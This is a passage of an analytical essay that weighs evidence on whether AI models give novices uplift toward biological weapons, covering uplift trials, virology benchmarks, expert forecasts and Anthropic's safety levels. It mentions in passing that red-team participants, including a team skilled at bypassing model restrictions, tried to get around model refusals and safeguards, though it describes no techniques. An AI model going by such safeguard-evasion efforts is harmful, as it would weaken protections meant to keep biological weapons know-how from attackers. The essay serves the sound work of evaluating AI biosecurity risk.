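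She told more stories like these in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. A new Soviet laboratory staffed by accomplished virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from experienced colleagues, and American veterans told her that they had needed about two decades. A Belgian researcher spent a year in New York mastering one technique and then couldn't repeat it at home, perhaps because the water was different. A Russian weapons scientist told her that terrorists would find the whole process easy, but he changed his mind after she asked him to go through the stages one by one.

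Living material makes the problem worse, in her view, because organisms respond to small differences in handling and surroundings. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Semafor that virologists still can't reliably predict the impact of each new COVID-19 strain, despite intense study, so nobody could know in advance how a newly designed pathogen would behave in a human population. This is a good argument against the idea that AI could simply invent a weapon for someone, but it matters less to Amodei's forecast. He was warning that more people might get through the difficult steps of production, and an attacker doesn't have to predict the consequences of an attack precisely to cause them.

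Sceptics raised their practical objections at the same time as the objection about Google. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Montague made both in the same article, and 1a3orn's second test dates from the same month. Amodei was therefore wrong to write in 2026 that sceptics "retreated" to practical objections after the one about Google had failed.

1a3orn illustrated that test with an example in which lack of knowledge accounts for 0.1% of the difficulty of making a weapon and some other obstacle for 99.9%, so a model can remove only the 0.1%. This is misleading, because an attacker has to get past every barrier. If lack of knowledge stops nine in ten would-be attackers, and lack of skill stops 99 in 100 of the rest, one in 1,000 succeeds. If a model supplied the knowledge, one in 100 would succeed, a tenfold increase, even though lack of skill was the bigger barrier. The increase would be much smaller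 if the people who lacked the knowledge were also less skilled than the others, which is quite likely, and there would be no increase if lack of skill stopped everyone.

### Testing the historical analogies

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey made the fullest reply to this objection in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They want analysts to stop assuming that tacit knowledge keeps anyone safe. They break technical projects down into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and performing procedures, which a model can describe in words. They questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus in a laboratory. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. This conclusion goes further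 than their evidence, because they questioned the models but did not test whether beginners could follow the advice in a laboratory.

Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training, learned the chemistry from the internet and repeatedly had to solve problems his instructions didn't cover. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about the RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey think his work was easily more complex than handling animal viruses.

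Breivik's case shows that a lone amateur can complete a long technical project. It is much weaker evidence of how often amateurs succeed, because Brent and McKelvey picked him for having succeeded, and people who give up tend not to become case studies. He also worked with chemicals rather than microbes. Olvera explains in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, that a trace of contamination is usually negligible in chemistry, whereas a single stray microbe can multiply and take over a culture within hours. A biological procedure can therefore be less complex than Breivik's and still be harder for a beginner to get right.

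The case also creates a more awkward problem for Brent and McKelvey, because Breivik managed without AI. If he shows that determined amateurs can teach themselves from the internet, he also suggests that they don't need a chatbot. AI might help people with less patience than Breivik, but his case isn't evidence of that uplift. The results of Anthropic's small laboratory pilot in 2024 were ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped, but everyone, including the people who had only the internet, did surprisingly well on some fairly basic tasks.

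The skeptics' analogies also have weaknesses. Stepnogorsk was producing weapons for a state, and a terrorist might settle for far less, especially with a contagious agent. Stepnogorsk's staff also succeeded in the end. Written protocols weren't enough for them, but having experts on hand when something went wrong made a big difference. Amodei expects a model to give similar help, guiding an average person over weeks or months, much as technical support staff help someone with a broken computer.

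Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that a novice can't tell whether the model's guidance is correct, and that even perfect instructions don't give anyone the skill to carry them out. She also thinks people pass on some knowledge only by working side by side, often without noticing, and that other knowledge belongs to a team as a whole and disappears when its members separate. If she is right, a chatbot can't do what the visitors to Stepnogorsk did.

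Both sides also cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, the cult recruited scientists and had hundreds of millions of dollars, yet its nerve-agent attack on the crowded Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. Olvera describes the cult's attempted biological attack, which harmed nobody because its specialists made mistakes at several stages. One reader of Olvera's essay, who had worked with DNA, blamed "freakish incompetence" and thought a first-year university student could do much of what Olvera considers difficult.

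Ignorance may also have contributed. A paper that 1a3orn quotes mentions a hypothesis that the cult's chief biologist misunderstood something basic about the agent he was working with. ChatGPT readily explains this point, so a chatbot might have corrected that mistake but not the others. Amodei sees the cult as an example of a fairly skilled group that still could not make contagious weapons, and he fears AI would remove that limit.

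Part of the dispute is about definitions. Brent and McKelvey hold that knowledge stops being tacit once someone puts it into words, so they can divide the supposed barrier into parts and ask whether a model can explain each one. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that definitions built around laboratory tips leave out most of what she means by tacit knowledge. Researchers have to run experiments to find out how a beginner with a very good adviser would do in a real laboratory, because neither definition predicts that.

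She doesn't rule out that AI could help. She told Hear This Idea that people tend to jump from zero to 100% whenever a new technology appears, and that they should ask instead whether it helps by half a per cent or by 10%. She agreed that 10% would be a lot. She also complains that most assessments look only at the early stage of designing an agent, but Gryphon's questions covered every stage, though only on paper.

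### Results that outsiders couldn't check

1a3orn compared relying on Anthropic's summary to relying on "I know a guy who said this, and he seemed pretty smart". Researchers can be badly wrong about what their own experiments show, and nobody else can tell without seeing the data. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as a problem for the whole subject. It finds the real-world effect of AI on biological weapons unclear, partly because key evidence about attackers, their technical bottlenecks and the safety tests is confidential.

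The best defence of secrecy came from an employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, in the comments on 1a3orn's post. The employee wrote that people in this field often have evidence they believe would be dangerous to share, so their views rest partly on things they can't publish. The employee also admitted that someone who has misinterpreted a secret example is still wrong.

1a3orn agreed with most of this, but argued that an organisation seeking new laws based on secret information has to be above reproach. 1a3orn said it should explain what would count as evidence that models don't add to the risk, and should invite its critics to collaborate and pay them for it.

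Anthropic did some of this by hiring an outside firm, Gryphon, and briefing officials. But Gryphon was working for Anthropic, and the officials presumably saw only what Anthropic chose to show them. Their concern is evidence that the examples were alarming, but it doesn't show that they were typical. Anthropic could have asked a skeptical virologist to confidentially grade a random sample of the answers and then publish one paragraph on whether the company's summary was fair. That would have cost little and given an attacker almost no information.

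### Who gains from the warning

Anthropic sells access to its models but doesn't publish their weights. A law against publishing the weights of powerful models would hurt its open-weight competitors but not Anthropic. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was publishing the weights of its own models, accused Amodei, Altman and Hassabis of trying to capture the regulation of AI. Two years later David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing the same goal through fear-mongering. Both men were posting on X about AI regulation in general, not about the biology results.

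1a3orn also raised concerns about money from Open Philanthropy, a charity that had funded the people behind most of the papers the post criticised. 1a3orn suggested that the charity may have sincerely paid for research that happened to lack control groups, or may have "got what they paid for". Commenters replied that grantees generally choose their own projects. They added that 1a3orn's source for the opposite view, that knowledge isn't the main obstacle, was a paper by a researcher at an institute the charity had also funded.

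A more general version of the complaint is that AI developers choose the standards by which others judge them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI technologists of replacing established safety methods with ill-defined ones of their own. The paper is about the military use of AI, but the point fits the 2023 study fairly well, since Anthropic helped decide what counted as dangerous and then reported the outcome in its own words.

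In his 2026 essay, Amodei responds that Anthropic acts on its beliefs even when doing so reduces its profits. He says the classifiers that block dangerous biology account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models. He also says the company has supported laws in California and New York that require large developers to be open about their safety practices, and that it tried to spare smaller firms.

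This only partly answers the accusation. Amodei worries that rivals could save money by dropping their classifiers, and a law requiring everyone to use them would remove that advantage. An exemption for small firms also doesn't help a large developer of open-weight models, which can't make people who download a model run a classifier alongside it. The joint letter on DNA screening, which Quiroz reported, fits the accusation less well, because screening doesn't handicap open-weight models.

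People can also argue against publishing some models without asking anyone to trust a company. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a forum post, estimates that publishing models able to help amateurs significantly would kill around 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic. The author puts the deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million and the added risk of such a pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. Multiplying 30 million by 0.1% gives only 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires an added risk of about 0.33% or a deadlier pandemic. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain, but readers can see its assumptions and change them.

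1a3orn wants to count the benefits of open models as well, and argues that if they sped up cures for several cancers, that could outweigh even a hundred attacks like the 2001 anthrax attack, which killed five people. A commenter objected that the worst cases are pandemics, which could do far more damage. So this argument also depends mostly on how likely one thinks a pandemic is.

A financial motive is a reason to give less weight to claims that rest on Anthropic's word, but it doesn't make them false. The motive affects the 2023 red-teaming results more than the forecast, because outsiders could test the forecast on later models.

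### Are the threat models sound?

The most systematic criticism came from *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), written by 13 researchers at universities, research institutes and AI companies. They asked whether there was a sound theory of how AI would increase the risk, and whether researchers had robust ways to test it. They examined two theories, one that a language model gives an attacker information and helps with planning, and another that specialised AI tools trained on biological data help someone design a new agent.

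Peppin and colleagues compared four published studies of language models. One had no internet-only group, two found no statistically significant uplift, and in the fourth Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 models without saying how many people had taken part. Gryphon had been involved in three of the four, so the evidence was less independent than it looked. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the public models of the time didn't meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet, much as a US government commission on biotechnology had in January 2024. They cited the 150 hours of red teaming only as an example of developers testing their models, and didn't assess it.

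The lack of a significant result is weaker evidence against a real effect than it sounds. Suppose 25 people use a chatbot, 25 use only the internet, and the chatbot doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%. A study of that size would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in three. Peppin and colleagues mention small samples as a limitation. They also state that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, although the significance of the Claude 3 result is listed as unclear in their own entry for it.

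The skeptics have a stronger case when they ask for an analysis of the whole chain, from an attacker's intention to the release of a live agent. They knew of no study that measured how better information changes the chance of completing the later steps, and the 2023 study didn't measure this either. They also cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. They take this as a sign of high barriers, but it could equally support Amodei's argument, because he fears that AI will make the number much larger.

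They note that more computing power doesn't always make a model more capable, and that smaller models sometimes match larger ones, which is another reason to doubt the forecast's extrapolation from computing to biology. They also recommend paying more attention to specialised biological tools than to general-purpose models. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects that distinction to fade. He predicts in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people will soon ask general AI agents, which will run the specialised tools and explain the results in plain language.

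Peppin and colleagues call the danger a future risk and write that it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss it, so their review doesn't contradict a forecast about 2025 or 2026. It also soon became outdated. They had already reached the same assessment in the version they posted in December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), and Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution a month before they presented the final version in June 2025. Anthropic's business may be a reason to discount its warning, but several of the review's authors work for Cohere and Mistral, rival companies that publish the weights of some of their models.

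The chain that Peppin and colleagues describe begins with someone who wants to cause harm. Amodei thinks the best objection to his own view is that people may not carry out such attacks even when AI makes them able to. He has rarely seen it raised, although a commenter on 1a3orn's post did so in 2023, betting that people still wouldn't carry out such attacks once models became smarter. Amodei suggests several reasons why this might be true. An attacker could easily be infected, can't choose the victims, and would have to work patiently for months, which most disturbed people can't do. But he considers this a flimsy protection, because ideologically motivated terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have been patient, and it takes only one success. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major attack over a few years. If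 the commenter is right, the world will be safer than Amodei fears, but that wouldn't refute his forecast to the Senate, which was only about what people would be able to do.

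## What have controlled experiments and knowledge tests found since?

Since 2023, several groups have compared beginners who use a model with beginners who have only the internet, which Anthropic's study did not do. Beginners with a recent model do far better on written work. In the largest public laboratory trial, only about one beginner in 17 finished the main tasks, and having a model made no clear difference.

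### RAND's planning exercise

Gryphon helped RAND with an early experiment of this kind, on models from the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how 12 teams of three people planned a biological attack on paper. The attackers in the four scenarios ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two also had a language model, a different one for each team. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), and RAND combined the biological and operational scores into one measure of viability.

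Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one 3.52, and no plan in either group reached the satisfactory range. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of a model of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points. The exercise is therefore good evidence that these models didn't raise a typical plan from 3.5 to 5, but it can't rule out an improvement of half a point.

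Casagrande had given the Senate forum a more worrying preliminary account in December 2023. He wrote that teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" but showed no significant difference on the scientific side. The published scores support the scientific finding better than the operational one. On biology, teams with a model scored lower on average (3.38 against 4.13), but the difference wasn't significant. On operations, teams using one of the models beat the internet-only team in three scenarios and tied in the fourth. Teams using the other model won once, tied once and lost twice.

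The operational advantage therefore seems limited to one model. Only four teams used that model in the main comparison, so the advantage could easily reflect who was on those teams. The two accounts may also use different scores, because the experts revised theirs at a two-day meeting, which lowered the averages by more than half a point. Casagrande may have used the earlier scores, but that is a guess.

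The people on a team mattered more than the model. RAND added two teams with little experience of either biology or language models. Their plans came last and third from last among all 15, even though they had a model. A third added team, skilled at bypassing models' restrictions, had the best score (5.24), although fewer experts scored its plan, and they did so without the meeting that lowered the other teams' scores. RAND found from the logs that this team's biology score came mainly from careful reading of published research. That result is consistent with the view of skeptics who thought a library might help an attacker as much as a chatbot.

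One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and the teams using it went back to search engines. So RAND tested models with at least some of their safeguards on, whereas Amodei's forecast was about models without them. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning an attack was beyond the models of the time, but added that they hadn't measured how far beyond. RAND also claimed more broadly that language models don't increase the risk of an attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this might overstate the results, because the exercise dealt only with writing a plan.

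### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI published a larger trial on 31 January 2024, six days after RAND publicised its own. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Gryphon wrote five tasks, one for each stage of developing a biological weapon, and its experts marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. Most people finished in about three hours.

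On a ten-point accuracy scale, the model raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. That result depends on the number of comparisons, which was 50: five measures on five tasks in two groups. At the usual 5% level, two or three of the 50 would look significant by chance, so researchers who run many tests require stronger evidence from each. The standard correction for 50 tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

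So the trial gives weak evidence of a small benefit. OpenAI doubted that conventional significance tests suit this work. These tests are designed to limit false alarms, but for a developer checking for danger, missing a real effect is worse.

The experts and students used different models, so these results don't establish that experts gain more from a model than students do. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. Nobody gave students the unrestricted model, although that combination matters most for Amodei's forecast.

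When OpenAI watched people search, it also found that instructions and troubleshooting advice for dangerous work were easier to find online than it had expected. Since biological attacks have nonetheless been rare, it inferred that the bottleneck was more likely to be access to a laboratory or expertise in fields such as virology. This supports the skeptics' doubts that a lack of information is what stops attackers, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to favour the skeptics.

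### A test that models pass and virologists mostly fail

Models' scores on written tests then rose quickly. The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed with colleagues and released in April 2025. Its questions are about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure and how to fix it. The virologists who wrote them tried to choose practical problems whose answers aren't on the internet. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, report that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions matched to their fields, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk*.

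The test's harsh format helps explain an expert score as low as 22%. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a candidate has to pick out all the true ones and none of the false ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right once in 16 attempts, and a ten-statement question about once in 1,000.

The format also magnifies differences. Suppose every question has six statements, and a candidate has the same chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. A virologist who is right about 78% of the statements would score $0.78^6$, or about 23%. A model that is right about 87% of them would score $0.87^6$, or about 43%. These are close to the real scores, so o3 may have doubled the virologists' score without having twice their knowledge, by making a little over half as many mistakes.

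That is still an impressive result for a general-purpose model, and it supports the forecast that models would supply missing knowledge. Ho and Berg consider this test much more informative about biological risk than the other common ones because it covers practical know-how. They think a model that did badly would probably add little risk, but they regard high scores as ambiguous because an amateur would also need equipment and manual skill. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a more recent model, similarly warns that the test measures knowledge relevant to the risk rather than the ability to carry out a misuse from start to finish.

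### What experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* tried to connect scores like these to the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. It asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026. The superforecasters' median rose less, from 0.38% to 0.7%, according to Forecasting AI Futures.

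Most respondents thought models wouldn't reach this milestone until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had reached it by April 2025.

The 1.5% figure can't simply be taken as the new risk, because people who thought the milestone was at least five years away may have pictured a far more capable model than o3. They might have given a lower figure if they had known how soon a model would pass. The survey is firmer evidence that specialists had underestimated the models' progress on tests than it is of the current risk.

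The respondents also thought safeguards would work. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular live virus. With protections against jailbreaking and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the baseline.

### The British government's results

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing. In one comparison, non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

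People often confuse the odds, which are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, with the probability. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a 10% success rate in the internet group to 34%, and a 50% rate to 82%. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely", which is roughly correct only if very few people succeed without it.

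AISI also found that models had outscored biologists with doctorates on its open-ended questions since 2024, and that the best models were up to 90% better than experts at helping to troubleshoot experiments. It confirmed in a laboratory that some instructions written by models were feasible, which makes its written results more convincing, although beginners may still fail with instructions that work for trained staff.

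Transformer quotes a stronger finding from the institute's internal studies, that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with the right access. It is unclear from the quotation whether most of the participants succeeded or only a handful. AISI said it hoped to publish more of its laboratory results, which would help to clarify this.

An American pilot published the same month, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), put complete beginners in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Pilots like this have had ten participants or fewer, too few to measure much. With five people in each group, even four successes in one group and one in the other would not be a statistically significant difference.

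### Beginners at a computer

Researchers published two much larger studies in February 2026. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and programming experience, and most did one longer task each, either with the models or with only the internet.

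Access to models slightly more than tripled accuracy, from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without models scored 22.2%. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the three other tests with expert scores.

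The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, novices using models scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The study's results may therefore reflect the models' accuracy and how faithfully novices copied their answers more than what the novices learned. Copying a model's answers is enough to pass a written test and might be enough to write a plan.

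The advantage of using models disappeared on one long virology task, where people with models scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect this removed the need to search for it. If so, much of what a model contributes is finding the right information quickly. The result is shaky, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

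Novices were also badly overconfident. When completely sure of an answer, those with models were right about 45% of the time and those without about 35%.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, is the best public evidence on what happens there. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, mostly at the nonprofit Active Site, recruited 153 people, mainly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day from late June to late August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

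The models ran without safety classifiers, so this trial came closer than RAND's to the conditions of Amodei's forecast. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial. It commented on the design but had no authority over it. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Participants received goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant items. The tasks represented the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

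Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The groups did not differ statistically significantly on the separate tasks either, but the group with models did better on most of them. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this as a positive trend. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

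The conversations with the models help explain the poor results. The models could give participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. As a result, although participants with models placed their first orders sooner than the internet group, they were no more likely to order the right things. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

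These results don't fully support either side. Growing cells requires sterile handling and an eye for healthy cultures, which are standard examples of tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves to do it. Assembling DNA depends more on information that a computer could supply, but the models were poor help with it. A better model might fix that, but it is less clear how it would improve a beginner's manual skill.

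### What a result of four against five can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main comparison is imprecise. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to a quarter of the internet group's 6.6% or raised it to about 17%. Five people in the internet group succeeded, and the other group would have needed about 13 successes for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size, with so few successes, had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

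This trial excludes the dramatic effect that many people expected, but not a doubling, which would matter a great deal to anyone worried about rare disasters. Given four successes in 77, the true success rate with a model was probably below 13%, while the researchers had planned for about 40%.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what 77 forecasters predicted before they saw the results:

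| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were the least accurate. There were only 17 virologists, so the gap between them and the others could be luck, but the result casts some doubt on the 2023 study, which relied on specialists to judge how much a model's answers would help someone else. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how many ways a beginner can ruin it. In the earlier survey, forecasters had made the opposite mistake about written tests, where models improved much sooner than they expected.

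Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a sensible change in response to one trial of models that were already ageing. If a repeat found that 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% succeeded without them, the forecasters' median estimate would rise to 0.7%.

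### Agents that use biological tools

All of these trials tested whether a model could help a person. RAND's 2026 assessment, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues), examined whether a model could operate specialised biological software by itself. Researchers use such software to design proteins or predict how a virus might change, and running it normally takes expertise. The assessment tested seven leading models as agents, meaning they could browse the web, run programs and carry out several steps without help.

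Many of the agents scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a certain function. They did worse when they had to work out what a realistic project needed. In two case studies the agents managed to operate a tool, but most couldn't do so consistently, and they often failed because they mishandled data. Giving them more biological detail didn't reliably help. Models with private weights often refused, or a filter stopped them, especially when a task involved viruses.

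Lee and colleagues conclude that AI agents may make these tools usable by non-experts and that this possibility deserves more targeted tests. The assessment had no human comparison group, so it doesn't measure uplift. It is also more about designing new biological agents than making known ones. It is mainly relevant to the prediction that chatbots and specialised tools would merge, which seems to be coming true, though the combination works unreliably.

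### Why the tests disagree

A rough calculation from the two studies of February 2026 supports the view of Chan and colleagues that models help mainly with work done on a computer. If the odds ratio of 4.16 from the computer tasks had carried over in full to the laboratory, about 17 of the 77 people with models would have completed the core laboratory tasks, but only four did.

The tests measure different things. A written test measures knowledge, and a novice can pass it by copying answers. A planning exercise also requires someone to combine many answers into a plan, but the plan only has to persuade a panel of experts, who may miss an error or object to something that would have worked. In a laboratory, every error counts, including mistakes in manual technique, but people can see from a failed experiment that something is wrong, and Active Site's participants could try again as often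 as they liked. The studies collected in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) also differ in size and in whether the participants were experts, students or novices, so there is no reason to expect their figures to agree.

A laboratory trial is the closest of the three to a real attempt, but Ho and Berg pointed out before the Active Site results appeared that it may overstate the danger if it supplies a laboratory that an attacker would have to build. They said it may also understate the danger if it ends too soon or the participants don't care enough. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately. It also stopped after eight weeks and paid participants by the hour.

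The age of the models is a bigger problem for judging the forecast. The trial took place just as the forecast window opened. Participants had the models of June 2025 for most of the trial, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. Developers had more than a year after that to correct errors like the wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Users may also get better at working with models, since the participants had only four hours of training. Chan and colleagues also describe systems that plan and carry out physical experiments themselves, which could matter more than better advice if people without expertise got access to them.

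A repeat with the models of late 2026 might not find a large effect. Higher test scores had not predicted the first result, and some of the beginners' difficulties had little to do with the quality of the answers. When Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters about a repeat in 2026, the median prediction was that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks, rising to 11% in 2030. That would be slow progress, but the forecasters had just seen their first guesses miss by a wide margin and may have overcorrected.

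## What do the developers' own later assessments say?

Anthropic tests each major model for biological danger before releasing it, and publishes its conclusions. In March 2025 it thought its models couldn't reliably guide a novice towards a biological weapon. Two months later, shortly before the forecast window opened, it was no longer confident of this. It has treated its leading models as too dangerous to release without safeguards ever since, though it hasn't demonstrated that any of them can guide a novice through every step of making a weapon.

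These judgments matter because testing the forecast requires switching off a model's safeguards, which a developer can do with its own model but few outsiders can. They also come from Anthropic, the company that made the forecast.

### The warning signs of 2023

Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, eight weeks after the hearing. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic placed the Claude models of the time at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities. Such a model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but they would be too unreliable to use or no better than what a search engine could find. A model would reach ASL-3 once it substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks.

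The distinction between the levels therefore depended on how reliable the answers had to be and how much they added beyond what a search engine provides, two questions the 2023 study had left open.

Anthropic's policy also called for a safety margin, so that its tests would flag a model while it was still a sixfold increase in scale away from real danger. At the growth rates Amodei gave the Senate, developers would use up that margin in between seven months and a year. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, posted on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it hadn't designed the tests in one area to establish the margin and that its techniques couldn't predict such margins with confidence. This is a serious weakness in an early-warning system, because a company that can't measure the margin may not discover a danger until it has arrived.

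In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei recalled telling the Senate that models might pose serious biological risks within two to three years, and thought that progress since then had kept pace. He said the risks didn't exist yet but were approaching fast, and that he wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic reached ASL-3 in 2025. It did so within about six months, although he ran the company that made the decision. His wording of the forecast was looser than in his Senate testimony, as was the wording in Anthropic's October 2024 post.

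### From falling short to not ruling it out

In *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025), Anthropic judged that its models were below the level at which they would substantially raise national security risks. The company had run small planning experiments with employees and outside participants. Its models seemed to help, but even the best plan would have failed. Expert red teamers disagreed about the model. Some noticed that its knowledge of certain aspects of weaponisation had increased, while others thought its plans still had too many critical failures to succeed.

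Anthropic expected to need ASL-3 safeguards soon and was preparing them. It activated them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They tightened security for the model's weights and added classifiers to block a narrow range of dangerous help.

The March and May announcements differ partly because the burden of proof changed. In March Anthropic addressed whether its models could reliably guide a novice, and in May whether it could be sure that Opus 4 couldn't give significant help. A company could answer no to both questions about the same model. But Opus 4 also scored better than its predecessors.

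In September 2025 Anthropic described the danger as low in probability and high in impact. It added in a footnote that the size of the risk, and even its own ability to estimate it, were subjects of "healthy debate" inside the company.

### What a ratio of 2.53 means

The most quoted evidence about Opus 4 comes from one of Anthropic's two-day planning trials, which compared people using only the internet with people who could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Each group had eight to ten members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic hired the participants through the contracting firms Sepal AI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute compared seven developers and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic, although OpenAI had run one on GPT-4 in 2024.

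Anthropic reported the result for Opus 4 as an uplift of 2.53 times:

$$\frac{\text{average score with Opus 4}}{\text{average score with the internet only}} = 2.53$$

The plans of people with Opus 4 scored, on average, 2.53 times as high as those of the internet-only group. That is a big difference, and it goes in the direction Amodei had forecast. Since no plan could score above 100%, the internet-only group averaged at most about 40% of the available marks, so its plans were, on average, missing most of what the markers were looking for.

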